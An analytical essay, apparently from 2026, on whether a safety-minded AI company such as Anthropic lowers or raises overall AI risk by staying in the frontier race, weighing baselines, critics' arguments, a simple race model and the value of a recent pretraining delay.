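Which comparison matters depends on who is choosing. The company's board can stay in the race or leave it, but it cannot choose a world without powerful AI, so it has to compare the 15% risk if it stays with the 20% risk if it leaves. Governments have more options. If they could agree on a slower, jointly supervised programme with a 5% risk, they should compare the race with that. The board should also take that programme into account if the company's own conduct makes such an agreement more or less likely.

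The answer also depends on whether doing nothing means never founding the company or closing it today. If its founding made its rivals hurry, closing it now might not slow them down. Carrying on could then be the company's best choice, even if nobody should have founded it.

### Anthropic's reasons for staying in the race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company was founded in the hope of making the danger from AI smaller "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". In his view, the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed.

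Amodei expects Anthropic's example to improve other companies too, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they joined because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but some outside evidence supports his claim. According to GovAI, 11 other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

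Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could do so safely. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The risk figures above exclude such benefits, so someone could accept that AI adds 14 points of risk and still want it developed.

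Anthropic used a similar comparison in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the difficulty a collective action problem. It argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers, and that a responsible company that paused alone could no longer do safety research.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments. A company can go a long time unable to prove either that a risk is low or that it is high, and a pause during that time would probably look like a false alarm. For example, more than nine months after introducing stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling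 evidence that its models posed a high risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

The old commitment also gave Anthropic's staff a strong reason to find that a model had not crossed any of the next thresholds, because the company might have had to stop if they found that it had. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, but doesn't think they made unreasonable calls. He allows that a unilateral pause could one day be the best way to warn people of the danger, but does not want to promise one in advance.

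In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for Anthropic if things have an 80% chance of going well when it gets there first but only 60% when anyone else does. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first. By staying, it raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But this assumes that its presence doesn't affect how its rivals behave. If competing with Anthropic makes them cut corners, and the chance of a good outcome when one of them is first falls to 50%, the overall chance is 60%, the same as if Anthropic had stopped.

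### The critics' comparisons

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cite the dropped commitment to pause and allege that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

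The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Amodei could accept this and keep his comparison, because a 15% risk of catastrophe is not safe even if the risk would otherwise be 20%. The charge about branding is separate, since a company can lower the risk and still mislead people about how much remains. The signatories do not seem to share a baseline either, since some want AI built as fast as possible and are unlikely to be comparing Anthropic with a world in which nobody builds AI.

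In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, addressed researchers at AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that they have real reasons to stay, because they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough. He also thinks no company or country is prepared to build AI safely, so he rejects the argument that a particular one must build it first. He asks researchers to compare their jobs with what they could do elsewhere, for example at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that stays under human control. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to that work.

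Bengio also recalls the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control. It failed within a year, he writes, because neither side would leave the race first. He means this as a warning against treating a race as inevitable, but defenders of Anthropic could cite it to show how hard such agreements are to reach.

Others question whether a Race to the Top needs a leader that pushes so hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He believes that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and that spreading them therefore does not make up for the extra speed. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. Since Anthropic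 could follow without leaving the race, its defenders need to show that leading is better than following, as well as better than Anthropic not existing.

A harsher argument is that safety research inside a company can do net harm by helping it release more models. Under Anthropic's old policy, for example, the company could not release a sufficiently dangerous model until staff had built the required safeguards, so building them also made the release possible. Suppose each release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and safety research cuts this to 1%. If the company would have released one model without the research but releases three with it, the total risk rises from 2% to almost 3%.

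Research that halves the risk of each model does net harm here only if it more than doubles the number of releases. If the company would release its models anyway, the research makes them safer. Karnofsky does not believe any leading company will slow down much because of a voluntary safety policy. If he is right, the research probably doesn't cause many extra releases, and the argument for net harm is weak. But if companies would hold back models they could not make safe, their safety teams may be speeding up the AI race.

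### Whether another competitor raises the risk

Even a safety-minded AI company adds a competitor to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster if it wins.

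When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which they keep racing even though the expected value is negative.

A much simpler contest shows how competition can have this effect. Suppose *n* companies have equal budgets and each spends a share *f* on speed. A company's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and if it wins, its system is safe with probability 1 − *f*. Companies care only about winning safely, so each chooses *f* to maximise

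f / (f + the others' combined shares) × (1 − f).

If the companies all reason this way, each settles on f = (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is one-third for two companies and two-fifths for three. The table also includes two cases in which a newcomer commits to a lower share.

| Companies in the race | Share that each ordinary company spends on speed | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary companies | 33.3% | 33.3% |
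| Three ordinary companies | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Two ordinary, plus a newcomer that spends 30% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Two ordinary, plus a newcomer that spends 10% | 35.9% | 32.8% |

The newcomer that spends 30% on speed is more careful than either of the others was before it arrived, but it still raises the total risk because the others respond by hurrying. The newcomer that spends 10% also makes the others hurry, but is careful enough to lower the total slightly. The break-even point is about 16%, roughly half of what the others spent before, so being somewhat safer than one's rivals is not enough to justify joining this contest.

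The figures are invented, and the contest leaves out any safety methods the newcomer might share with its rivals. If those methods made safety spending more effective, a less cautious newcomer could still do good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances, as can mergers, limits on resources and ways for companies to bind themselves. So their model doesn't imply that every new entrant does harm. For Anthropic, the question is whether it can hold back enough while competing for customers, and whether what it teaches its rivals makes up for how much it hurries them.

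### The empty chair and the replacement

Someone considering a safety job at an AI company faces a similar problem. If she turns it down, the job may stay vacant or go to someone else. Suppose she would reduce risk by 10 units a year and the next candidate would reduce it by 8. She contributes 10 units compared with a vacancy, but only 2 compared with her replacement. Using the replacement as a baseline can help people avoid despair, but here it also affects which job does more good.

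To choose, she also needs to know what she and the other candidate would otherwise do. Suppose she could do work worth 7 units at an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The table adds up both people's work.

| If she turns the company down | Total if she takes the job | Total if she joins the evaluator | Gain from taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair stays empty | 10 | 7 | +3 |
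| Someone from outside safety work fills it | 10 | 7 + 8 = 15 | −5 |
| Someone leaves safety work worth 6 to fill it | 10 + 6 = 16 | 7 + 8 = 15 | +1 |

Her ability is the same in every row, but her best choice depends on who would otherwise fill the job. She should take it if nobody else would, and leave it if the replacement would be a newcomer who adds to the number of people working on safety. If the replacement would come from another useful safety job, the two choices are nearly equal.

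The replacement baseline can also excuse harmful work. Suppose the job does 10 units of harm by helping the company race, and the replacement would do 12. Taking the job then scores +2. The same reasoning would let Franz the torturer excuse himself because Hans was ready to take over. An employee who compares her achievements with leaving the job unfilled, but her harms with those of a worse replacement, is choosing whichever baseline favors her.

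The supply of replacements is also limited. Suppose 100 safety researchers work at the leading companies, and 40 other people could replace them at a loss of 2 units each. If one researcher leaves, the companies lose 2 units of safety work. If all 100 leave, the companies lose 680 units, 80 from the 40 posts that are refilled and 600 from the 60 that stay empty. Bengio appealed to all the researchers at once, so the effect of a single departure is little help in predicting what would happen if they did as he asks. The defenders would regret the loss of 680 units. The critics might expect a mass departure to slow the companies down, and would also count what the researchers achieved elsewhere.

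Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes such a choice. He is leaving for METR, an independent evaluator, and says competition pushes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic has since begun giving some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. This access weakens one of the reasons Bengio accepts for staying, although it may not give evaluators any power to change what the company does.

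### Six weeks on the schedule, three days in the model

Anthropic's recent training delay shows how much the measured size of a safety decision can depend on the baseline. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's November 2026 announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

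The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the decision would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, and thinks this slightly underestimates the delay. Much of the progress toward later models continues because Anthropic's other research goes on while pretraining waits.

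Lifland also estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table gives the median delays if the waiting periods applied throughout the time when AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
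|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait could matter more than a six-week delay to one training run, because it would apply to each new model. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer period are very uncertain.

The six-week and 2-to-3-day figures are compatible because they use different baselines. Anthropic measures from its own schedule, while the AI Futures Project measures from a forecast of what would have happened without the delay. The first figure is closer to what the company gives up, and the second to how much extra time everyone gets. Neither measures the reduction in risk. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worth far more than three extra days.

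Outsiders also cannot see the schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished training other models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. If so, the delay would resemble a forest credit based on an inflated forecast. Another commenter replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. The embedded evaluators could resolve the question if Anthropic let them inspect its earlier plans and publish their findings.

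### Facts that would change each side's mind

Suppose again that the total risk is 15% if the careful company stays in the race and 5% if everyone coordinates. Let *r* be the risk if the company leaves and the others race on, and let *q* be the chance that its leaving brings about coordination. If staying offers no chance of coordination, leaving is better when

r − (r − 5)q < 15, or q > (r − 15)/(r − 5).

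| Risk if the company leaves and the others race on | Chance of coordination needed to justify leaving |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 17% | 17% |
| 14% | None; leaving lowers the risk anyway |

If staying itself had a 10% chance of leading to coordination, the requirement in the 20% row would rise from 33% to 40%. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much the company improves the race and how likely it is that the race can end by agreement.

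The evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals is strongest for measures they can adopt without falling behind, such as publishing a safety framework. Karnofsky says that regulators, too, care a great deal about not slowing the industry, and that they find it much easier to require what companies already do. Both sides need to explain why Anthropic would influence rivals in some ways but not others. Defenders say its good practices spread but doubt that a pause would, while critics who want it to stop think its speed influences rivals more than its safeguards do. Rivals' response to the 14-day waiting period will be informative because waiting is a real competitive disadvantage. If they copy it, Anthropic's influence is greater than its critics suppose, and a longer pause might spread too. If they use the time to catch up, that supports Karnofsky's warning but also suggests that the Race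 to the Top stops working when a safety measure puts a company at a disadvantage.

There are some signs that coordination is possible. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter, signed by staff at rival companies and endorsed by Anthropic, that asks for the ability to control the pace of development. However, calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down, and an agreement without China would cover only part of the race.

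Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. So even this critic would go back to comparing Anthropic's course with its rivals' if talks failed. Amodei would have to abandon that comparison if he came to believe that nobody could build powerful AI safely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so continuing development at full speed while waiting to see whether talks succeed can reduce their chances.

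Whether companies can keep to an agreement may depend on what they know about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The companies can race indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a slower pace. Evaluators who can see what each company has built, and are free to tell the others, would help a company slow down without fearing that rivals are secretly pulling ahead.
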